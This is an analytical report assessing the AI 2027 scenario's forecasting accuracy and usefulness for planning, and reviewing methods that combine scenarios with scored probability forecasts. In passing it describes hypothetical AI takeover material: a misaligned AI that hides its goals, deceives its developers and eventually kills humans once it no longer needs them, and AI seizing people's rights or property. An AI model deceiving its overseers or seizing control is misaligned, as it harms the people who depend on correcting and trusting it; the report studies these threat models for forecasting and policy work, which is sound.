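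The tracker's creator noticed that dangers were arriving earlier than the abilities that were supposed to produce them. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in the spring of 2026. The tracker matches it with the story's Agent-2, a model from early 2027, and lists it as about a year early. But the story's Agent-1 is already good at hacking in late 2025, so if Mythos corresponds to Agent-1, it was a few months late.

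FutureSearch's forecasters helped write the timelines supplement to AI 2027 and were its most cautious contributors, with a median of 2032 for superhuman coders. A year later, in *AI 2027 Update* (2026), they found many details of the story "scarily close" to reality and moved their median to 2031, but admitted that they had no way to measure how many details were right.

One of FutureSearch's matches is good. In the story, the US Department of Defense starts contracting directly with the leading AI company in early 2026, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Another match is much looser. In May 2027 of the story, the AI company sidelines or fires employees who sympathize with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of its demands. Both involve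 a conflict between safety and government work, but a company losing contracts is different from employees losing their jobs. A long story contains so many details that a sympathetic reader can nearly always find one that resembles the news.

### Did other forecasters do better?

A forecast with a modest hit rate can still be impressive if everyone else did worse. In October 2026, Todd judged AI 2027 one of the most accurate of the forecasts he compared, most of which had predicted far too little progress. AI 2027 has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that point. However, Todd's overall judgment relies on the authors' own figure of 70–90%.

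The AI Digest survey provides a more independent baseline. It asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast how AI would stand at the end of the year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they shared much of the AI 2027 team's outlook. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
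|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents also overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern, so two of AI 2027's most visible errors were common among people who expected rapid progress. AI 2027 was much more accurate than the survey on revenue. Its forecast of $18 billion for the leading company was 10% below OpenAI's actual figure, while the survey's median forecast for the combined revenue of three companies was about half the true total. The comparison somewhat favours AI 2027, because it came out a few months later and the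 survey had respondents start from an August 2024 revenue figure.

The survey also asked for probabilities, so its forecasts can be scored. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for AI acting autonomously. All three happened. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and about 0.12, and the average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to judge anyone by. But even this limited scoring is impossible for AI 2027's story, which describes AI that could help terrorists build biological weapons but gives no probability for it.

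### What the early record shows about 2027

Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2027 with the AI Futures Project, gave a warning in the autumn of 2025 that applies to most of this evidence. He said that the early predictions mainly extended the improvement in test scores, while the later ones depend on a more controversial theory about AI improving itself. Success with the early predictions therefore isn't necessarily a reason to believe the later ones.

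How much the early record should change someone's mind depends on which views they are comparing. In this invented example, a reader in April 2025 considers three possible futures and asks how likely each was to produce a record as good as the one AI 2027 had by mid-2026.

| Future | Belief in April 2025 | Chance of such a good early record | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates its own research and leaps ahead | 30% | 60% | 44% |
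| AI keeps improving without a leap | 40% | 50% | 49% |
| AI progress stalls | 30% | 10% | 7% |

(To get the last column, multiply the two before it and divide by the total, which is 41%.)

The reader becomes noticeably more confident in a leap, but only because a stall now looks unlikely. Steady improvement remains the most probable of the three. Second Thoughts makes the same argument without numbers, saying that the leap and steady improvement views make similar predictions until AI becomes far more capable. Lifland replied that evidence to distinguish them would appear earlier, but would need careful interpretation.

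METR's report is the kind of evidence Lifland meant. The controversial theory includes AI roughly doubling the speed of AI research, and someone who expected only steady improvement would not have predicted that for 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Together, the early record and METR's report are a good reason to take the story's account of 2027 seriously as a claim about technology, though the report does not settle whether the speed-up will continue to superintelligence.

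They help much less with the politics. AI 2027 was right that the Pentagon would work directly with a leading AI company, but wrong that China would combine its AI projects by mid-2026. FutureSearch thinks China is less likely to play a major part in the next events because it was absent from the past year's. In the story, the contest with China is the main reason the committee considers keeping a suspect AI in use, so the race ending could fail as a forecast even if the technology arrives on time.

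## How does AI 2027 do as a planning tool?

A scenario planner would ask four questions about AI 2027. Is the story internally consistent? Does it separate what is nearly fixed from what is still open? Does it offer contrasting futures? Did it change what decision makers believed or did? Readers can answer the first three from the text, but answering the fourth requires evidence about the scenario's audience. AI 2027 does fairly well on consistency and badly on contrast. It has attracted an unusual amount of attention, but there is little evidence so far that it changed anyone's decisions.

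### Does the story hold together?

A story is consistent if its events could all happen in the same world and the people in it have good reasons for what they do. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests testing this by asking whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests. AI 2027 mostly passes this test. China steals the American model because it is well behind and the model is about to automate programming. The American company tells the government what its AI can do because it wants help protecting the model and because officials would be angry if they found out later.

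Before publication, the team ran more than a dozen games in which hundreds of people each played a government, a company or an AI. These probably helped, because with that many players, someone would likely have noticed if the plot required China to ignore its own interests.

On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked why the AI waits until 2030 to kill people if it improves so quickly in 2027. Lifland answered that the AI first needs robots, power plants and chip factories so that it can survive without humans, and even a superintelligence would need time to build them.

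The killing itself is harder to explain. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, and many of his co-authors put it close to 50% when they wrote the story. He thought that in a world like the one in AI 2027, keeping humans alive would require very little of the AI. The ending is therefore consistent with the rest of the plot but doesn't follow from it. An official could reasonably conclude from the story that humans might permanently lose control, and still doubt that they would all die.

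### What is fixed and what is open

Wack wanted planners to find the predetermined elements, such as the flood that must follow when heavy rain has already fallen upstream. For AI, the nearest equivalent is computing power. Companies order chips and start building data centres long before they use them, so much of next year's capacity is already on order or under construction. A hardware engineer who didn't believe in AI 2027's dates commented on the AI Futures Project blog that 2027 was getting "more and more set in stone" every day as chips moved through the factories. Computing power was also the part of AI 2027 that stayed closest to schedule in 2025.

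The AI Futures Project gives something like a list of fixed elements when it explains why its game starts in April 2027. It considers major government intervention unlikely before someone automates the work of a research engineer. It also thinks no company is likely to become secure enough to keep China out in the near future, and the race is getting closer. After April 2027, it expects governments to consider extreme moves.

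This division is useful, but it appears on a page about the game, and the story presents events on both sides of it in the same way. The AI Futures Project admits that this is a weakness of the form, because nobody wants to read "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the middle of a story. The scenario's footnotes and supplements help only readers who open them.

Whether something is fixed also depends on who is reading. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, points out that one actor might be able to change what another has to take as given. A European minister can't improve the security of an American AI company, so it makes sense for the minister to plan for a theft. The company's chief executive can improve it, but if he or she concludes from the story that China will get the model whatever anyone does, the story will have discouraged the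 reader best placed to prevent the theft.

### One path or several

AI 2027's two endings split only in the autumn of 2027, when the leading company already suspects its AI. A reader can use them to compare two responses to that crisis, but not to plan for a world in which the crisis comes much later or never.

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, shows how planners usually provide contrast. It presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and whether one developer dominates or many compete. In "Plateau", for example, a shortage of good training data limits AI to useful but narrow jobs. One ending is a calm period of cheap, widely shared AI. In the other, hackers remove the safeguards from a freely available model and launch a wave of attacks.

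To build its set of scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that could affect important decisions and cut them to nine that were fairly independent of one another. It treated each as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It then threw out combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest by similarity. For instance, it ruled out an American-Chinese arms race without AI that speeds up its own research, because it thought governments would be unlikely to start one. Ruling out a single pair of settings like this removes a quarter of the 512 combinations.

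That was a judgment of probability, but the centre made some choices for other reasons. It said it left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale "not because it is unlikely", but because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers. This is a sensible way to choose planning scenarios, but anyone who counted the ten endings to forecast the chance of misuse would get the wrong answer.

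The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates five scenarios that the office developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The experts began with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They eliminated the incoherent ones, which left 13, and voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties because it separates job losses from AI adoption. The report leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes.

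| | AI 2027 | Centre for Future Generations | Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures | One path with two endings | Five, with two endings each | Five |
| How the writers chose them | Best guess at each point | Nine yes-or-no factors, narrowed by judgment | Uncertainties combined, narrowed and put to a vote |
| Slowest progress | None: AI automates AI research in 2027 in both endings | AI stalls around 2026 | AI slows after 2028 |
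| Position on prediction | Aims for accuracy | "Not predictive" | "Not predictions", and likelihoods are out of scope |

A planner would prefer either of the larger sets, but planning scenarios go out of date even when nobody scores them. In Plateau, for example, AI progress has flattened by late 2026, which is the opposite of what happened. The centre never predicted a plateau, so this isn't a forecasting error, but an official can no longer use the scenario as written.

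If Lifland and colleagues are right about timing, all five British scenarios could also be too slow and leave out the case that matters most. The fastest, "Take-Off", is much like AI 2027, with the United States leading, China close behind, and AI systems hiding their goals. But in that scenario AI surpasses experts at virtually all mental work only from 2029. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues thought AI was roughly as likely as not to reach that level before 2028, unless someone deliberately slowed it down.

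### Who read it and what they did

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, write that millions of people have read AI 2027, including US Vice President JD Vance. The podcast is sympathetic to Kokotajlo's concerns and gives no source for the number. Many of those who opened AI 2027 probably didn't finish it, since it is about 50 pages long. Still, it clearly reached far more people than scenarios usually do. Lifland told AXRP that the attention it received was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

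The evidence about Vance is better, because it comes from him. *AI #117*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes a May 2025 interview in which Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The committee in AI 2027 faces a very similar dilemma, though Vance may well have held this view before he read it. He also expected "a relatively slow pace of change" in the economy and thought truck drivers would keep their jobs, so he apparently didn't believe the part of the story in which AI overtakes people at everything within three years.

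In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords mentioned AI 2027 when asking how the British government was preparing for AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The minister began the reply with the AI Security Institute, which was founded before AI 2027 was published. The question shows that AI 2027 had reached Parliament, but not that it had affected policy.

The game might have more influence per person than the story, since players spend four hours making decisions. The AI Futures Project says it has run more than 30 games with 8 to 14 players each, or at least 240 to 420 player spots in total. Players have included congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group says many found it helpful.

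RAND, Kahn's old employer, runs similar exercises on a larger scale. Rich Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions, each using one of nine crises, and describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten of RAND's exercises about the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. The 119 participants included senior officials.

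Attendance figures don't show whether anyone acted differently afterwards. Phadnis and colleagues recorded what transport experts recommended before and after their workshops. The AI Futures Project could similarly ask players before and after the game what they would do if a company caught its AI deceiving it, then check a few months later whether anyone had changed a real plan.

Lifland had also hoped that other people would build on AI 2027. To encourage this, the team offered $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. David Abecassis, who had advised the team early on, wrote an alternate branch, and several people submitted scenarios after publication, but Lifland said the submissions "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped". He was disappointed that so much attention had produced so little good work. He thought that people who came to AI safety through AI 2027 understood the danger more clearly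 than they would have if they had come to it another way, but nobody has compared them with other newcomers.

None of these examples shows a government or company making a different decision because of AI 2027. Some may have done so in private, but those decisions would be hard to attribute to the scenario, since officials have also watched AI itself improve enormously since April 2025, just as Shell's managers watched the oil embargo. But in a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, the authors put being correct first and writing for a wide audience second, and called targeting powerful groups "maybe third priority". Even Wack, who worked inside one company and could question its managers about their plans, found that no more than a third of its decision centres were really using his 1972 scenarios.

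### Testing a plan by writing it out

The AI Futures Project has since found a use for scenarios that is closer to Shell's. In what it calls "scenario scrutiny", someone proposing a policy tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At every step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story would have a reason to act differently. If the story works only when a government ignores its own interests, the policy has a weakness.

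One of the group's examples is the advice to beat China to AGI. Unlike a slogan, a scenario has to include what the United States does after winning by, say, a year. It might sabotage Chinese projects, sell China the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. Another example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In the autumn of AI 2027's story, the leading company suspects its AI can't be trusted, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would do little to settle whether the company should slow down, although the law might have prevented some dangerous products earlier.

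The method also changed one of the group's own plans. While writing AI 2040, the group wanted the United States and China to agree, in the story, to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. It then noticed that each country would need a way to verify the other's compliance, and that much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The group added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and says this changed its real policy priorities. This is better evidence of usefulness than a large readership, because the group names the decision and explains why it changed, but it only shows that the method changed the minds of the people who wrote the scenario.

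Wack had done much the same with his B3 scenario, which showed Shell's managers that carrying on as before would take three miracles. The AI Futures Project says that scenario planning explores many possibilities while its own method, scenario scrutiny, strengthens a single plan, but Shell used its scenarios for both.

A plan that works in one story may still be a bad plan. The group compares the story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but should not treat as a reason to hire the builder. Authors can also miss weaknesses in their own stories. After AI 2040 came out, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret having almost nothing important happen in it until America and China make a deal. He now thought serious domestic regulation should come first and would make a deal more likely.

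Testing a policy against only one future can also lead to rejecting a good policy. The AI Futures Project calls retraining workers a bad proposal because, in a world with AGI, machines could do the new jobs too. But in the British "Slow Burn" scenario, AI replaces mostly junior staff, who often take large pay cuts when they change careers, and retraining might help them a great deal. The AI Futures Project recognizes this danger and recommends policies that would work in many plausible worlds, which requires writing more than one scenario.

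### Can a useful scenario fail?

The main objection to judging scenarios by their usefulness is that almost any scenario can pass. Its defenders can call it useful if officials act on it, and can say it broadened officials' thinking if they don't. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI 2027 had helped to advance the discourse. He may be right, but almost any famous scenario's author could probably say the same.

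Planners can reply that they have failed by this standard, and admitted it. Wack abandoned his first scenarios because managers couldn't use them, and he was shocked by how few acted on the 1972 set. He learned both things without waiting to see what the oil price did. So usefulness can be easier to test than accuracy, as long as someone says in advance who should do what differently. For example, a planner might write that within a year of reading the scenario, at least one leading AI company should pay outsiders to try to steal its model. If no company does, the scenario has failed at that task.

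This is a good reply, but it mostly describes what planners could do. AI 2027 came with dozens of numbers for AI progress but no comparable targets for its readers. The closest it came to one was the reward for alternative scenarios, and by Lifland's account the results were disappointing.

Even with clear targets, a planner using this standard would count a false story as a success if it persuaded people to act.

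### Preparing for the wrong year

AI 2027 has a date in its title, which makes this gap a practical problem. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a charity has $12 million for AI safety research. If its directors think AGI will arrive at the end of 2027, they might spend $6 million in each of the two years. If AGI arrives at the end of 2031 instead, the charity will have had no money for the last four years. Spreading the money evenly over six years would avoid this, but if AGI did arrive at the end of 2027, the charity would have spent only $4 million and have $8 million left over. The directors can't choose sensibly between these plans without some idea of how likely each date is.

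A government that was sure the scenario would happen in 2027 would also reject any project that takes five years, possibly including work on technology for verifying an international agreement. If the predicted events then didn't happen that year, officials who had rushed to prepare might ignore the next warning, even if it was better supported.

Kokotajlo told the hardware engineer that the group had always given probabilities spread over several years, with medians later than 2027. The engineer replied that 2027 had become the group's "claim to fame", and that he was far from the only person who thought the authors were highly confident in it. Both were right, and that makes the date hazardous, because a reader could act on the title without ever seeing the probabilities.

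Shell's phantom scenarios, in which the oil crisis came later, were designed for this kind of uncertainty about timing. AI 2027 has no delayed version, though AI 2040 partly serves as one. In AI 2040, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments hadn't intervened. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team deliberately gives its scenarios different default years because it is unsure of the timing. The two default dates are about three years apart, but a reader who sees only the titles would think the gap was thirteen years.

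## Can scenarios and probability scores be combined?

Planners can combine scenarios with scored forecasts, and several groups have done so since 2020. They write contrasting stories about a distant year, work out what each story implies for the next year or two, and ask forecasters how likely those early signs are. Nobody has yet shown that organizations make better decisions as a result.

### Early questions about distant futures

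In 2020, J. Peter Scoblic, who runs a consultancy on preparing for the future, and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with probability forecasts. They thought the two had opposite faults. RAND had just written four scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from triumph to collapse, and a government can hardly plan for all of them. A good forecaster can estimate the chance that a naval skirmish will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year, but officials want to know how much China will threaten American interests over the coming decades.

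Scoblic and Tetlock proposed giving each scenario a cluster of short-term questions. For the scenario in which China triumphs, they suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020, and whether the Chinese economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Each question had to be clear enough that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. Forecasters would keep updating their probabilities, so planners could notice a change before any of the events happened.

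Axios' *A new science of prediction* applies the idea to the coronavirus pandemic. In one scenario life soon returns to normal, and in another the disruption lasts for years. If forecasters doubted that an effective vaccine would be available by the following spring, officials should prepare for the longer disruption.

In the interview *The Only Winning Move*, Scoblic said that people who tell themselves a scenario isn't a prediction may still start looking for evidence that it is coming true. Fixed questions also give planners some protection against this, because the resolution criteria are written beforehand.

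The answer to both China questions was no, but this was little evidence against a Chinese triumph, because growth above 10% was unlikely in any scenario. A useful question has an answer that is likely in one scenario and unlikely in another.

### How one answer changes the odds

Suppose that an official has three scenarios for AI and gives them odds of 50%, 30% and 20%. The official asks whether AI will pass a certain hard test by next June, and judges how likely this is in each scenario. AI then passes the test. (All the numbers are invented.)

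| Scenario | Starting odds | Chance of a pass in this scenario | The two multiplied | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 50% | 20% | 10% | 24% |
| Progress continues steadily | 30% | 50% | 15% | 37% |
| Progress accelerates | 20% | 80% | 16% | 39% |

Dividing each product by their total, 41%, gives the new odds. The scenario that was least likely at the start is now narrowly the most likely. If AI had failed the test, the new odds would have been about 68%, 25% and 7%.

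The official has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. An AI that passes one test will probably pass a very similar one, whichever scenario is true. If the official treated the second pass as separate evidence, the probability of the accelerating scenario would rise to 57%, although the official would have learned almost nothing new. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore wanted the questions in a cluster to be as different as possible.

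The calculation ranks only the scenarios on the list. The division makes the new odds add up to 100% even if the real future is one that nobody wrote down. The official could reserve 10% for "something else" and shrink the other starting odds to match, but would then have to guess how likely a pass was in a future that nobody has described, and the test result can't show whether that guess is right. "Something else" falls to about 3% if the official guesses 10%, and rises to about 20% if the guess is 90%.

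If an event happens that was unlikely in every scenario, the list of scenarios may be incomplete. If a pass had a 1% chance in the first scenario, 2% in the second and 5% in the third, seeing one would raise the third scenario's probability from 20% to 48%. A sensible official would worry less about that ranking than about why a pass was so unlikely in all three.

### The objections of 2021

The forecasting journal *Foresight* published a version of the proposal in 2021 with six commentaries. According to its editor, Tashman (2021), in *Preview of Foresight #63 (2021-Q4)*, most commentators objected that scenarios are about plausibility and that people can't really think in probabilities when the future is uncertain. The objection relies on a distinction between risk and uncertainty. An insurer faces risk because it knows roughly how many houses burn down each year, but someone planning for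 China in 2050 faces uncertainty, with no such record and no complete list of what could happen.

Robert Fildes, one of the six, described a more practical doubt in a later article, *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*. He wrote that the commentators accepted that superforecasters had real skill but thought it too slight to be decisive.

In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) answered the critics. In a passage that Tashman quotes, they say that people can make two opposite mistakes. They can believe something is forecastable when it isn't, or give up on something they could have forecast. Planners should ask which mistake is more likely in a given setting and which they should worry about more.

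This is a good reply, because forecasters may do well on Chinese trade next year and badly on China's power in 2050, and the proposal needs only the trade forecast from them. But someone still has to judge how likely each early event would be in each distant future, and no track record exists for that judgment.

For AI, the answers to early questions may be more useful than the forecasts. Superforecasters, for example, thought it very unlikely that AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. A planner who relied on that forecast would have been misled until the result came in, and would then have learned a lot. Fildes similarly suggested that superforecasters might be more useful for checking whether a scenario still fits the facts as they develop.

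### An early trial

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version in *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), which described three scenarios for 2025. In one, the AI industry boomed while tension between the United States and China rose. In another, it boomed while tension fell, helped by remote work across borders. In the third, tension rose and the industry declined. The center left out the fourth combination, in which tension fell and the industry declined, because the experts it consulted thought it unlikely.

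The team broke the scenarios down into broad trends, chose at least one measure for each, and asked a crowd of mostly graduate students to forecast those measures. It then compared the forecasts with projections based on past figures. For example, the crowd expected US-China trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection. The projection's margin of error was $156 billion wide, so the team divided 142 by 156 to get a score of about 0.9 for the departure from trend.

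The crowd expected tension and military spending on AI to rise faster than past trends implied, so Page and colleagues favoured the two tense scenarios. This was a good choice, since by 2025 the AI industry was booming and relations with China were poor. But the ranking of the scenarios depends heavily on how the trends are weighted. The team scored each trend by averaging its measures. The growth of remote tech work, measured only by remote software jobs, scored 5.2. Rising tension, which included the trade figure, came next with an average of 0.6. A simple average of the trends behind each scenario would have put the world of falling tension first, at about 0.9, and the tense boom second, at about 0.3. The team chose not to calculate this average because it would have magnified any errors in the choice of measures.

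### Five steps from RAND and Metaculus

In 2026 RAND and Metaculus published a fuller method called integrated strategic forecasting. Their AI example starts with the question of how AI will change now that companies sell AI agents as desktop programs. The other details in the right-hand column are invented.

| Step | What the team does | In the AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the issue | Agrees on the topic, the period and who will use the results | How desktop agents will change AI by 2029, for a labour ministry |
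| 2. Break down the scenarios | Writes scenarios, traces each one to its causes and early signals, and turns the signals into forecasting questions | In one scenario offices hand routine work to agents. An early signal would be insurers agreeing to cover agents' mistakes |
| 3. Map the questions | Groups the questions by cause and puts the most informative first | The insurance question goes under "trust", ahead of one about prices |
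| 4. Feed the forecasts back | Updates the scenarios, and rechecks its assumptions after a surprising answer | Insurers refuse to cover agents, but offices adopt them anyway, so the team rethinks the importance of trust |
| 5. Report and repeat | Briefs officials in time for their planning, then starts again | The ministry sees the new odds before it sets its training budget |

The fourth step helps with the problem of the missing scenario because the team revisits its assumptions when an answer surprises it, instead of only adjusting the probabilities of its existing scenarios.

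There is no evidence yet that the method improves decisions, and RAND and Metaculus call it exploratory. A fair test would have some officials plan with it and others without it. The evidence about its parts is not very encouraging. Goodwin and Wright (2025), in *Can Narrative-Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, found little evidence that scenarios reduce bias in forecasts, though they think this may be because researchers used short scenarios that the forecasters had not helped write. Fildes cites a study in which people wrote scenarios about the Syrian refugee crisis and forecast its course. Those who wrote better scenarios did not forecast more accurately.

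Officials may also ignore the results. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study that found two government forecasting efforts had essentially no effect on policy. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason. Officials who know that an event has a 20% chance of happening still don't know whether anything they do would change that chance. The report recommends asking conditional questions, such as how fast AI would progress under different investment or diplomatic policies. It also recommends that officials agree in advance on what would make them reconsider their plans. For example, if AI systems were doing more than half of AI research, officials would need to revise any plan that assumed slow progress.

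### Finding questions worth asking

All of this depends on good early questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, tested a way to find them. The researchers asked 21 experts and three skilled forecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000. Each person then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate. An event could depend on an earlier one, which is why the institute calls the result a tree. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with full resolution criteria.

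Eight forecasters then estimated the chance of a "yes" to each question and how worried they would be about extinction after a "yes" and after a "no". The researchers used these numbers to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. A question has a low value if it asks about an event that would make forecasters much more worried but almost certainly won't happen.

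Among questions closing by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. One of the best was whether AI systems would take away people's rights or property on a large scale, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. It scored 3.55% of the maximum possible value, while a popular question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%.

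The popular questions were easy to beat because their writers had not been trying to inform estimates of extinction risk. Even at 3.55%, one answer would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The scores also come from only eight people predicting how they would change their minds. Researchers can check some of those predictions in 2030, but the extinction question stays open much longer. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lists it, with four of the most informative early questions, in a series that ends in July 2100.

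Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested in *CruxBench* whether AI models could write such questions. They took 293 questions from a betting market and asked eight models to suggest, for each one, a smaller question that would close within 30 days. They then measured how far the market moved when the smaller question was answered. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits (a unit of information), compared with 0.007 for a moment chosen at random and 0.129 for the best moment chosen in hindsight. More capable models have come out since and may do better.

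Small differences in wording mattered a lot. One market was on whether the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by December 31. Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, while another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, asked whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved by 0.135 bits when police arrested two suspects on October 25. It moved by only 0.002 bits when prosecutors charged them four days later, because traders had already reacted to the arrests.

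### Voting on which story came true

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks its AI panel about three whole scenarios, which describe slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. Panellists forecast what percentage of the panel will say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matches reality. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario.

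These figures are expected shares of a vote, not the chance that each scenario will come true. Suppose one expert is sure that progress will fall between the moderate and rapid descriptions, and that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid one. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist will choose the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that none will. Both would answer 23%, although they have very different views of 2030.

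The institute itself first reported the results as the probability of each scenario. A commenter on its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, pointed out that the question was only about which scenario would match best, and the institute promised a correction. The same discussion led to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), which argues that even the slow scenario describes AI close to AGI, so people who expect much less have no scenario that fits. The institute replied that the slow scenario also covers anything slower, and the rapid scenario anything faster.

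That reply lets every panellist choose an answer, but it makes the result less informative. A vote for slow progress could mean useful assistants or a complete stall. A vote for rapid progress could mean the world described or the superintelligence of AI 2027, so the question can't test AI 2027's most important claim.

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047. In its November forecasts, the AI Futures Project expected even more capable AI roughly two decades earlier. Questions that resolve early and would lead both the survey respondents and the AI Futures Project to update their forecasts would be especially valuable.

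For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked panellists how likely various disasters would be under each of its specific scenarios of AI progress. An official could use those answers even if they disagreed with the panel about which scenario is most likely. But if AI progress follows the moderate scenario, nobody will be able to score the forecasts that assumed rapid progress.

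### Rewriting a passage of AI 2027

Metaculus has written forecasting questions based on AI 2027, but the scenario's authors could have put some into the story themselves. Take China's theft of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, in February 2027. The passage might have read like this:

> There is a 35% chance that people working for the Chinese government will copy a leading American company's most capable AI model between January 2027 and June 2028, and that the US government or the company will publicly confirm by the end of 2029 that this happened in that period. The company must be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, and the thieves must copy the model's weights, which are the numbers a computer needs to run it. If any of these conditions is not met, the forecast resolves as no. In this story, the theft happens to OpenBrain in February 2027, but the month, the names and the way the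 thieves get in are only illustrative.

The 35% is an invented figure, the product of a 50% chance of a theft and a 70% chance that a theft would become public. The forecast's Brier score will be about 0.42 (0.65²) if the answer is yes and about 0.12 (0.35²) if it is no. Spread evenly over 18 months, 35% comes to only about 2% a month. The story can still set the theft in February, but a theft in November 2027 would count as a success for the forecast.

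The new version is also fairer to critics. Under the current wording, an admirer could count any Chinese hacking of an AI company as a hit, and a critic could call a theft in April a miss. The drawback is that the answer has to depend on what becomes public, so if China copies a model and nobody finds out, the answer will be no.

Later events in the story need conditional probabilities because many of them depend on the theft. AI 2027 might give a 40% chance that the US government takes control of the company's security within six months if the theft happens. If there is no theft, or nobody discovers it, that forecast can never be scored.

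### The cost in work and readability

The rewritten passage takes well over a hundred words for a point the story could make in one sentence. The most thorough tracker of AI 2027 follows 53 predictions, so rewriting them all this way would add more than 5,000 words. Writing good criteria is also slow. The conditional trees project ran for about a year and a half, and McCaslin and colleagues list the amount of labour it required as a primary limitation. They suggest shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions, and using AI for some of the work.

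AI may soon also reduce the effort that forecasting takes. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* quotes Tetlock as saying that it is strange to spend so much time improving human probability judgments when AI may soon match or beat the best human forecasters. But Dai and colleagues found that the models they tested were still poor at choosing which questions to ask.

The AI Futures Project has a point that readers don't want probabilities in the middle of a story. AI 2027 could keep most of its prose and give perhaps ten claims a probability, a date range and resolution criteria. The criteria could go in an appendix, but the probabilities and date ranges should appear beside the story, since many readers never open the footnotes.

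The authors could choose the ten by following the advice of Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, who told the Harvard audience that researchers should start with questions policymakers care about. Knowing the chance of a theft would help a security official decide how much to spend on protecting AI models. Few officials would act differently if they knew the chance of a 6–4 committee vote, so that detail can stay in the story without a probability.
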